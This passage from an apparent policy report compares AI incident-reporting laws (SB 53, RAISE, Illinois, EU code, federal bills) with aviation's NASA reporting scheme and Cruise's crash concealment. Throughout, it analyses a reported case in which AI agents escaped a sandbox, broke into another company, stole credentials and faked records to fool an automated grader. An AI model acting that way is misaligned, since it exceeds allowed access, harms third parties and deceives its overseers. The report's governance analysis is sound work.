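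A small change in that fear could change a developer's decision about whether to admit a failure. In the earlier hypothetical example, the developer did better to keep quiet as long as the chance of discovery was below one third. Suppose ten employees know about a failure, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does is 40 percent, so the developer does better to report. If a colleague's dismissal halves each person's chance to 2.5 percent, the chance that at least one tells an outsider falls to 22 percent, and the developer does better to keep quiet.

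The figures are invented, and real employees influence one another. The example still illustrates why the researchers' warning about a chilling effect matters even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are still safe, so the cautious ones will avoid all such conversations. OpenAI could reduce that effect without revealing anything about the case by stating precisely what staff may discuss with evaluators, on which apps and with whose approval.

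From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports received from covered employees. A rise in reports will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more has gone wrong or that more people are willing to report problems. After the events of 2026, zero reports from companies with thousands of employees would more clearly suggest that people with concerns were not reporting them.

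## Incident reporting laws tested on the Hugging Face intrusion

Incident reporting laws make companies responsible for disclosing safety failures, rather than relying on employees who take a personal risk by reporting them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 was the only American law in force that required frontier developers to report safety incidents to a government. A state official later concluded that the break-in didn't qualify as a reportable incident under the law.

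### What the three states require

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, all define a critical safety incident in the same way. Any one of four events counts:

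- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage)
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

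If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft until it led to a death or an injury.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
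| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First anonymized summary | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

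An ordinary report can be very short. California's form covers the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests in any of the three states. California officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators may receive redacted versions.

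In California and New York, the fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with billions in funding and little revenue has the same duty to report, but would not face these fines for failing to.

### Applying the definition to the break-in

Within weeks of the break-in, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The first three categories are easy to rule out. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but that counts only if it causes an injury.

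The fourth category is harder to apply because it combines several conditions. One is that the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this could be argued either way. After getting past OpenAI's restrictions, the agents had tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every available means, and in July outsiders didn't know whether they had tried to hide anything.

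The evidence published in August doesn't settle the question. The faked records that Wijk and colleagues found sound like deception, but the agents meant them for the automated grader, not for people. California could argue that OpenAI uses the grader to check its models, so fooling the grader means deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that the agents left the sandbox by exploiting a software flaw, which defeats a control without deceiving anyone. It could add that it wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, so the agents had little monitoring to subvert. If this last argument succeeded, a developer could avoid the duty to report by monitoring its models less.

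The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the law's wording supports them. It exempts only a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment. KQED's interpretation would also remove the duty to report when developers are running their most capable models with safeguards switched off.

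Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties. But the statute lists conduct that can create a catastrophic risk, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. The condition also concerns risk, so the limited harm shouldn't decide whether it was met.

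It is unclear what baseline the increase in risk should be measured against. If the baseline is what OpenAI already believed, a developer that had privately expected its models to behave this way could say that the incident demonstrated nothing new, and would have to report less than a complacent developer.

The duty to report applies only if all three conditions hold, so it may not apply even if each condition probably does. If each has an independent two-thirds chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 30 percent. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. They objected that a developer often can't tell whether the conditions hold without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt.

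At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so the evidence about faked records was not yet public. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The office's view doesn't bind the courts. The attorney general, who alone can seek a fine, has opened an investigation.

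The law did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's models either, or similar incidents at Meta. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that connected OpenAI to an earlier incident, not previously public, in which agents took over a German website in May. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state's first summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027, and it may be empty.

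### What a report would have added

If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI could have complied by submitting a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. The California form requires none of this. OpenAI's July announcement already contained more information than the form would have. The state still would not have learned about the missed warnings until late August.

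SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could matter more here than its reporting duty, because OpenAI's first announcement left out the earlier alerts. To prove a violation, the attorney general would have to show that the omission was material and concerned catastrophic risk. The law also excuses a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances, and an early account of an unfinished investigation may well qualify.

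If the law had covered loss of control without an injury, the timing of a report would have mattered more than its detail. A 72-hour deadline would have expired before the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, either on June 30 if counted from the June 27 alert or on July 8 if counted from the July 5 intrusion. California's 15-day deadline would have expired after the break-in, on July 12 or July 20.

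The state could probably have done little with a brief notice at the end of June. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write it, and might have asked whether the test should continue. This is a reason to require a quick notice, even though Arnold and Llerena think many incidents like this one could be reported on a relaxed timetable. They suggest sending a simple notice first and the details afterwards when a full report would get in the way of the response.

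The New York and Illinois laws also improve on California's in when the reporting deadline starts. In California, it starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and OpenAI's staff in June didn't think they had found anything so serious. In the other two states, it is enough for the developer to learn facts that would support a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred, so a company can't extend the deadline by failing to draw that conclusion from facts its staff already have.

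### The European code

The European rules fit the break-in better. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which commits developers to reporting severe disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights within fifteen. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the commitment, the developer must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

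Reports under the code must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement, the root cause and the corrective action. An honest analysis of the root cause would almost certainly have had to mention the warnings of May and June. Signatories must also check outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, for incidents, and give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents.

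The theft of credentials and private code from another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If so, OpenAI had until July 25 to report it, five days after it connected its agents to the intrusion. But the AI Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, so the AI Office could argue that the rules apply. OpenAI could respond that an internal test is research whichever model it uses.

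OpenAI has told reporters that it communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but not whether the AI Office was among them.

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not it has signed the voluntary code. That duty began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it began on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require corrective measures, and the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

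The Commission probably could not fine a developer for failing to report an incident in July, because it did not yet have that power. It has a stronger case over missed updates due after August 2.

### How the trigger became so narrow

Earlier versions of the state laws covered more incidents. Amendments to SB 53 in 2025 limited some categories to incidents that caused harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original RAISE Act covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request, according to Mondaq, and critical failures of technical controls, according to the National Law Review. The break-in would have fitted that list far more easily than California's definition, which New York adopted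 in its place in March 2026.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits as well as incident reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the break-in. Wiener, who was running for Congress on that record, still told KQED that SB 53 was a strong law.

Industry opposition probably helped to weaken the laws, and race pressure was part of it. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported in 2025 that opponents of SB 53 complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Only the complaint about trade secrets clearly comes from competition. That August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Granting the request would have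 spared OpenAI some duplicate work. It would also have tied OpenAI to the European code, which applies more plausibly than state law to the Hugging Face intrusion a year later, though the report would have gone to Brussels.

A month after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Fortune, 2026).

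OpenAI may have drawn a sincere lesson from the incident, but it also had a competitive reason to ask for regulation. It had started costly monitoring of its own agents and would gain from a law that made its rivals pay for monitoring too. In this case, race pressure pushes a company towards regulation so that it doesn't bear the cost alone. But the proposal concentrates on harm to third parties, so it might not cover agents that take over only their developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents had done by July 5.

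### How a duty changes the incentive to stay silent

The strongest argument for a legal duty to report is that it also binds rivals. A developer that discloses a failure voluntarily may lose customers to a rival that has the same fault but hasn't disclosed it. If every developer has to disclose such failures, customers can compare them fairly. But this requires the reports to be published, and the state reports are secret. The benefit also doesn't extend abroad. The Future of Life Institute found that Chinese developers must report unlawful content to the authorities, but those rules don't directly address catastrophic failures.

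California's maximum fine, currently $1 million, does little to encourage reporting. If the figures in the earlier invented example are in millions of dollars, reporting a failure costs the developer $100 million, and a failure that others uncover costs it $300 million. The fine raises the latter to $301 million. The developer then gains by keeping quiet whenever the chance of discovery is below 33.2 percent, compared with 33.3 percent without the fine.

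Keeping reports confidential probably does more to encourage disclosure. If a confidential report costs the developer only 20, because customers and rivals don't see it, the developer gains by staying silent only when the chance of discovery is below about 7 percent. But other developers don't see the report either, so they can't use it to fix the same fault.

The developer first decides whether an incident is reportable. Calling an event "unexpected tool use" instead of "deception" can remove the duty to report, and the wording of SB 53 makes that reading hard to call unreasonable. Developers have another reason to avoid the word "deception". To explain why an incident qualifies under the fourth category, a developer must state that its own model deceived it and demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. Few company lawyers would approve that statement if they had a defensible alternative,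 and a developer whose lawyers accepted more legal risk would report less than its rivals.

New York is in the best position to limit this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's new office can make rules to carry out the law, a broad power that California's agency lacks. The office probably couldn't drop the injury requirement, because it is in the statute, but it might be able to explain what counts as deception. California's Department of Technology must review some of the definitions in that state's law every year, but "critical safety incident" isn't one of them.

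Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The audits cover the developer's framework and transparency duties, which are in a different part of the law from incident reporting. An auditor could still check whether the company followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, and might notice a pattern of interpretations that favor the company.

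SB 53 also gives developers some reason not to look for failures. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for the assessments, though a developer must carry out whatever its own framework promises. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule encourages companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. The compulsory monitoring OpenAI has requested would address this directly by requiring developers to look for failures.

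Developer A would not have to file an incident report about the faulty filter in the Welsh example under the California, New York, Illinois or EU rules, because the model didn't deceive anyone and the student didn't hurt anyone. Its rivals could still learn more from that near miss than from many disasters.

### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have covered the break-in much more clearly. It would require every developer that trains a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Three of its four triggers don't require harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, and loss of control. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but agents that escape a sandbox and attack another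 company are out of control in any ordinary sense.

The reports would contain almost as little detail as California's unless the department wrote further rules, and the bill as introduced gave the department no power to demand documents. As a second source of information, the bill would require the largest developers, about five companies, to retain a licensed outside organisation, which would have to alert the government within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Only for risks that grave would the decision to alert the government no longer rest with the developer alone.

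By December the FRONTIER Act had been revised and there were two more proposals. The newsletter Transformer compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the states' reporting rules.

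Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. Approval alone would not have caught the break-in, which happened during internal testing, but it would give the regulator leverage afterwards. An official could delay Astra's release until OpenAI explained what had happened in May and June. That would be a far stronger threat than a $1 million fine, and race pressure would strengthen it because every week of delay would help OpenAI's rivals.

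The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would discourage reporting, because the victim could use the report in court. If it adds 100 to the cost of reporting and 100 to the cost of discovery, the developer in the earlier example gains by staying silent as long as the chance of discovery is below one half. Evaluators working alongside the staff would counter this by making discovery much more likely. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and the worst order would be to introduce liability before the evaluators, even by a short time.

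### Objections to wider duties

Critics of broader reporting worry first about the work it would create. The forms are short, but companies have to decide whether each strange event qualifies, and those operating in many jurisdictions have to do so under several deadlines. If every attempt to get around a restriction counted, agencies would receive more reports than they could read and might miss the important ones. Arnold and Llerena would use a broad trigger for brief notices and a narrow one for more demanding reports. They also favour periodic reports for less urgent matters, which would spare engineers paperwork during a crisis. The objection that state laws form a patchwork is weaker than it was in 2025, because the three states now share a definition and each allows an equivalent federal rule to replace its own.

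Leaks would be a more serious problem if reports were more detailed than they are now. A report explaining how agents escaped a sandbox would interest attackers, and one describing a training method would interest rivals. California lets only staff who need to know see the summaries of internal risk assessments. Arnold and Llerena agree that developers need firm promises of confidentiality, but object that some state laws restrict sharing so tightly that national security information could sit in a state agency where nobody could act on it. They also credit the public discussion in July, which included employees of rival companies, with raising many of the right questions about the break-in, and secret reports would not have allowed that discussion.

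The last objection is that reporting penalizes companies that cooperate. Arnold and Llerena observe that while disclosure is mostly voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. After OpenAI came forward, it faced a state investigation and repeated demands from Congress. When KQED wrote about the break-in, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such failures, or may have missed them or kept them quiet, and none of them was held to account. Some of the scrutiny of OpenAI was clearly deserved, since its agents had attacked another company, but a rival's lawyer could still see it as a reason to stay silent.

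A wider duty would reduce this unfairness by making everyone report. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies submit some information in anonymous or combined form. SB 53 keeps a developer's report secret from the public but doesn't bar the state from using it against the developer. In Illinois, the developer must send its report to the attorney general, the official who can sue it.

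## Confidential reporting in aviation and concealment at Cruise

In the 1970s, American pilots who admitted a mistake to the aviation regulator were telling the agency that could suspend their licences. For fifty years, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has avoided this problem by having pilots send their reports to NASA instead. Requiring reports by law doesn't guarantee candor. In 2023, the driverless-car company Cruise was legally required to report a crash to the federal government, but it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

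### Why pilots didn't trust their regulator

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA recounts in *ASRS*, its case for confidential reporting, that the United pilots reported the mistake through their company's new internal reporting programme. United then warned all its other pilots, but it had no established way to warn pilots at TWA.

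The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up its own reporting programme in spring 1975. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains why the programme failed. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA had run a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft. After about a year it revoked the scheme's promise of immunity, and it then received so few reports that it ended the scheme. Contributors to its near-miss research also believed it had manipulated or left out their data. Most aviation organisations therefore opposed the 1975 programme.

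The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA employed experts on human error and had no power to punish pilots. According to the FAA's chronology, quoted in *FAA History Lesson* (2008), the arrangement was meant to overcome fears that the earlier programme would not provide genuine immunity. Aviation organisations agreed to support it once the database left out airline names and aircraft makes and models.

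Aviation safety reports increased about tenfold when NASA replaced the FAA as their recipient in April 1976. The FAA had already promised to waive penalties under its own programme, so the change of recipient probably mattered more than the promise.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies 1,000 feet too low. The pilot reports the event to NASA on a form, online or by post. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets a 10-day deadline for the report, counted from the violation or from when the pilot became, or should have become, aware of it.

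Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may call the pilot for more detail. NASA then returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it, as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It removes anything else that could identify people or companies and destroys the original. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached confidentiality.

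Reports of crimes and accidents are an exception. NASA sends those to the authorities with the name still attached.

The FAA may not use the pilot's report to punish the pilot, but it may learn of the mistake in another way, for instance from a controller. It can then still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or licence suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
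- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report was filed on time.

The original waiver was more generous, since one report protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in two years, while the agency had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Congressman John Burton replied that the FAA had lost more than a quarter of the blocked cases because it had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed.

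Under the compromise that followed, a report protects only the person who files it. People kept reporting, and the number of reports NASA received each month rose from about 400 in the early days to 8,841 in 2023. Air traffic also grew a great deal over that period, but pilots evidently didn't need blanket immunity to come forward.

NASA publishes selected reports in a searchable database and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter. If a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends an alert to the airport, the FAA or another responsible body, but it can't order anyone to act. One early report described how controllers at Las Vegas had cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night, in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA passed on the warning. In 2023, after an alert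 about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that marked a closed area.

### Has the system prevented accidents?

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and more than 8,150 alerts. NASA now usually receives over 10,000 reports a month, though in February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. NASA says the reporting system contributed to wider changes, such as the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments, but concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

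The best evidence that confidential reporting made flying safer is the hazards that somebody fixed. Billings, one of the reporting system's founders, recorded that NASA sent out 130 alerts in the system's first quarter and received responses to 108, and that action was under way on 70. The Las Vegas case is especially persuasive because the same instruction had endangered two pilots and could have killed a third. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but cockpit alarms, radar and training also improved, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reporting.

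Some early assessments were less favourable. Bond told Congress that the FAA's regional directors all thought they had learned nothing significant from the reports. The directors had an interest in saying so, since Bond was trying to end the immunity. But the reporting system's own advisory committee, which strongly supported it, also conceded in 1979 that it had not yet led to significant changes in how aviation organisations worked.

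The number of reports is a poor measure of danger because people choose whether to report, and NASA warns that the reports are not a representative sample. Annual reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. Controllers supplied 44.5 percent of the reports in a 1979 analysis, but 3 percent in February 2026. They now have a separate reporting programme, so the drop is weak evidence about how many mistakes they make.

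NASA took a sharp rise in reports in 2023 as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. It may have been right, but reports would also have risen if flying had become more dangerous, and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), which covers a related programme for business aviation, concludes more cautiously that voluntary reports show where risk is concentrated, but not yet how much the risk has changed.

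Even a good report may get little attention. InvestigateWest once found that NASA fully processed only about 20 percent of reports, and the reporting system's director, Linda Connell, said its funding had been flat since 1997. Known hazards may also go unfixed. *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026) describes a study that found dangerous gaps still present near the airport almost two years after they had contributed to a midair collision.

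### The Cruise crash and what the company left out

Cruise, which General Motors largely owned, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit the woman, failed to detect that she was trapped underneath, and pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

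Early news stories wrongly blamed Cruise alone. Within minutes of the crash, the company had a short video that proved the Nissan had hit the woman first, and its leaders spent much of the night trying to correct the story. But at 3:45 the next morning, an engineering director told colleagues that the Cruise car had moved forward with the woman beneath it. Before the company briefed regulators that day, more than 100 employees knew this, including some who gave the briefings.

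By then Cruise also had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Staff planned to play it for officials without comment and answer any questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) quotes the later finding that Cruise's employees "remained silent" instead of explaining what officials had probably missed.

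Cruise gave different information to different audiences. In this table, NHTSA stands for the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

| Audience | What Cruise showed them | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| City police, fire and transport departments | The full video, with a good connection | Yes, according to its staff |
| NHTSA | The full video with connection trouble, then a copy within hours | Not in the first meeting, and not in a later written report |
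| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Unclear, because investigators could not establish which video Cruise played | Not in the first meeting |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Nothing at first, because it declined to see the video, according to Cruise's staff | No, according to the commission |
| Journalists | A clip that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman | No |

Cruise kept giving journalists the incomplete account after it had the full video. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and on October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars in California.

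### Mistake or concealment?

In January 2024, Cruise released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors (Cruise, 2024). The firm did not find evidence that Cruise's staff had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what the company owed the government and the public.

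This relatively innocent explanation has some support, because Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging with three city departments. But Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and the firm did not interview the regulators.

Ten months later, Cruise accepted a criminal charge that is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion. The company had given NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (Transport Topics) says that a report to the agency described the accident but not the dragging.

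A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't establish what any particular employee intended. But a bad internet connection can't explain an omission from a written report, and the people who write one have time to consider what to include.

### Rivalry, haste and distrust

Cruise competed with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, which also carried passengers in San Francisco, but Quinn Emanuel did not list competition among the causes. The executives' messages from that night are mostly about the press and the company's critics. One executive wrote that Cruise was "under siege", and another that "enemies" would attack it if it was too afraid to release a video that cleared it.

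Race pressure may have contributed less directly. Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco and had plans for several other cities. General Motors had told investors that Cruise aimed to offer its service as soon as possible, although it also said that the pace would depend on safety. A month of bad headlines could hurt a company that is trying to expand quickly while a rival keeps operating. One employee also told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned the company's plan for handling serious incidents because it took too much manual work.

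But a driverless-taxi company with no rivals would have had nearly the same reason to stay quiet, because it would still have needed state permits and the tolerance of a city where many people disliked its cars. Cruise's distrust of regulators and anger at the press are much better documented than fear of Waymo, and they are enough to explain the concealment.

Cruise was also unlikely to keep the dragging secret, because the police and fire departments had seen the video, NHTSA had a copy, and the victim had survived. On any reasonable estimate of the chance of discovery, it would have done better to tell every regulator at once. Its leaders were so preoccupied with one favourable fact, that the Nissan had hit the woman first, that they neglected the dragging. A rule that staff must begin every briefing with the worst thing they know might have done more to prevent this than a larger fine.

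### The price of being found out

Cruise's penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for General Motors. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian*, and required a plan for better reporting (Car Pro). Cruise paid another $500,000 over a criminal charge, under an agreement that deferred prosecution for three years (Claims Journal, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise offered California's utilities commission $75,000 to settle allegations that could have brought a fine of $1.5 million. Cruise eventually paid $112,500.

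The permit suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped operating, and Carscoops reported that nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and that the company laid off 24 percent of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. The concealment was not the only reason the business failed, but because of it Cruise lost a year in which Waymo kept carrying passengers.

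Cruise paid about twice the maximum that California can fine a frontier developer for failing to report an incident. The state has no permit to suspend, because developers don't need one to train or release a model. The nearest equivalent would be the pre-release approval proposed in the MONITOR Act. If Cruise is a guide, the power to stop a company from operating gives executives a much stronger reason for candor than a fine does, but only if they consider it when deciding what to disclose.

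### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

ASRS mainly protects individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake fears the FAA, which can promise to waive penalties. An AI researcher has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear their employer, and a regulator's waiver doesn't bind employers. Anonymity would help more, but it is harder to provide than in aviation. A report about a wrong altitude could have come from any of thousands of crews, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an expert could often guess which one a report described.

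Aviation also gives companies some protection. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) lets them disclose their own apparent violations to the regulator. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an FAA order of October 2026 that protects certain safety information shared by industry groups. A frontier developer would need something closer to these arrangements than to the better-known scheme for pilots.

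The pilots' waiver also excludes deliberate violations. Developer A's faulty Welsh filter would fit such a scheme well, since it was an honest mistake. But many serious failures in AI begin with a decision, such as switching off a model's safeguards for a test or resuming work before anyone has fully explained an intrusion. A waiver that covered those decisions would excuse much more than the pilots' waiver does.

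Confidential reporting in aviation also supplements compulsory investigation. An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and filing a report with NASA doesn't remove that duty. NASA (2021) describes its system as a complement to others that focuses on the precursors of severe events. A crash also leaves wreckage and flight recorders, so an airline can't conceal it. No American body has comparable powers over an AI incident. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI's invitation. Without compulsory investigation, a developer could use a confidential channel to conceal a serious failure while claiming to have reported it.

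The greatest difference may be how one company's failure affects its rivals. An airliner crash frightens people away from flying, so airlines lose when a rival crashes and gain by warning it of dangers. This shared interest has limits, as aviation organisations would not support the NASA system until it left out airline names. In arguing for the system, NASA warns that a company running its own reporting programme may be tempted to suppress information that puts it at a "competitive disadvantage". Most airlines with such programmes support sharing their reports with NASA, which can pass on the lessons without naming the company.

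A catastrophe would probably hurt all frontier developers, because the public and lawmakers would blame the whole industry. Developers have much less shared interest in preventing smaller failures, which are the kind a near-miss system is meant to collect, because a customer who loses confidence in one developer can switch to another. In this respect driverless taxis may be a better comparison than airlines, since Waymo kept operating after Cruise's disgrace and had one fewer serious competitor.

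## Confidential reporting schemes for AI developers

An airline can warn its competitors about a hazard through NASA without being named. AI developers have nothing as well established, but a few schemes let them disclose a failure to a limited audience, and industry groups and researchers have proposed more. A report harms a developer more if a rival's sales staff can read it than if only an engineer bound to secrecy can.

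### The SAFE exchange

On August 4, 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting for a coalition called the Open Secure AI Alliance. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that companies often investigate AI security incidents internally, so the lessons stay with them. SAFE would collect reports in confidence, look for safeguards that keep failing, and publish recommendations. It might also publish ready-made tests and rules for detecting attacks.

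Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the incidents that members would have to report. They are cases in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorization
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized.

Members would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its actions and the credentials it used. A company would have to report regardless of intent, even if it believed its test was a simulation, as Anthropic's instructions to Claude said. The Hugging Face break-in clearly qualifies, although a California official concluded that it fell outside SB 53. Claude's false murder tip probably doesn't qualify, because anyone may fill in a public form. Developer A's faulty Welsh filter probably doesn't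 either, because SAFE covers what agents do to computer systems.

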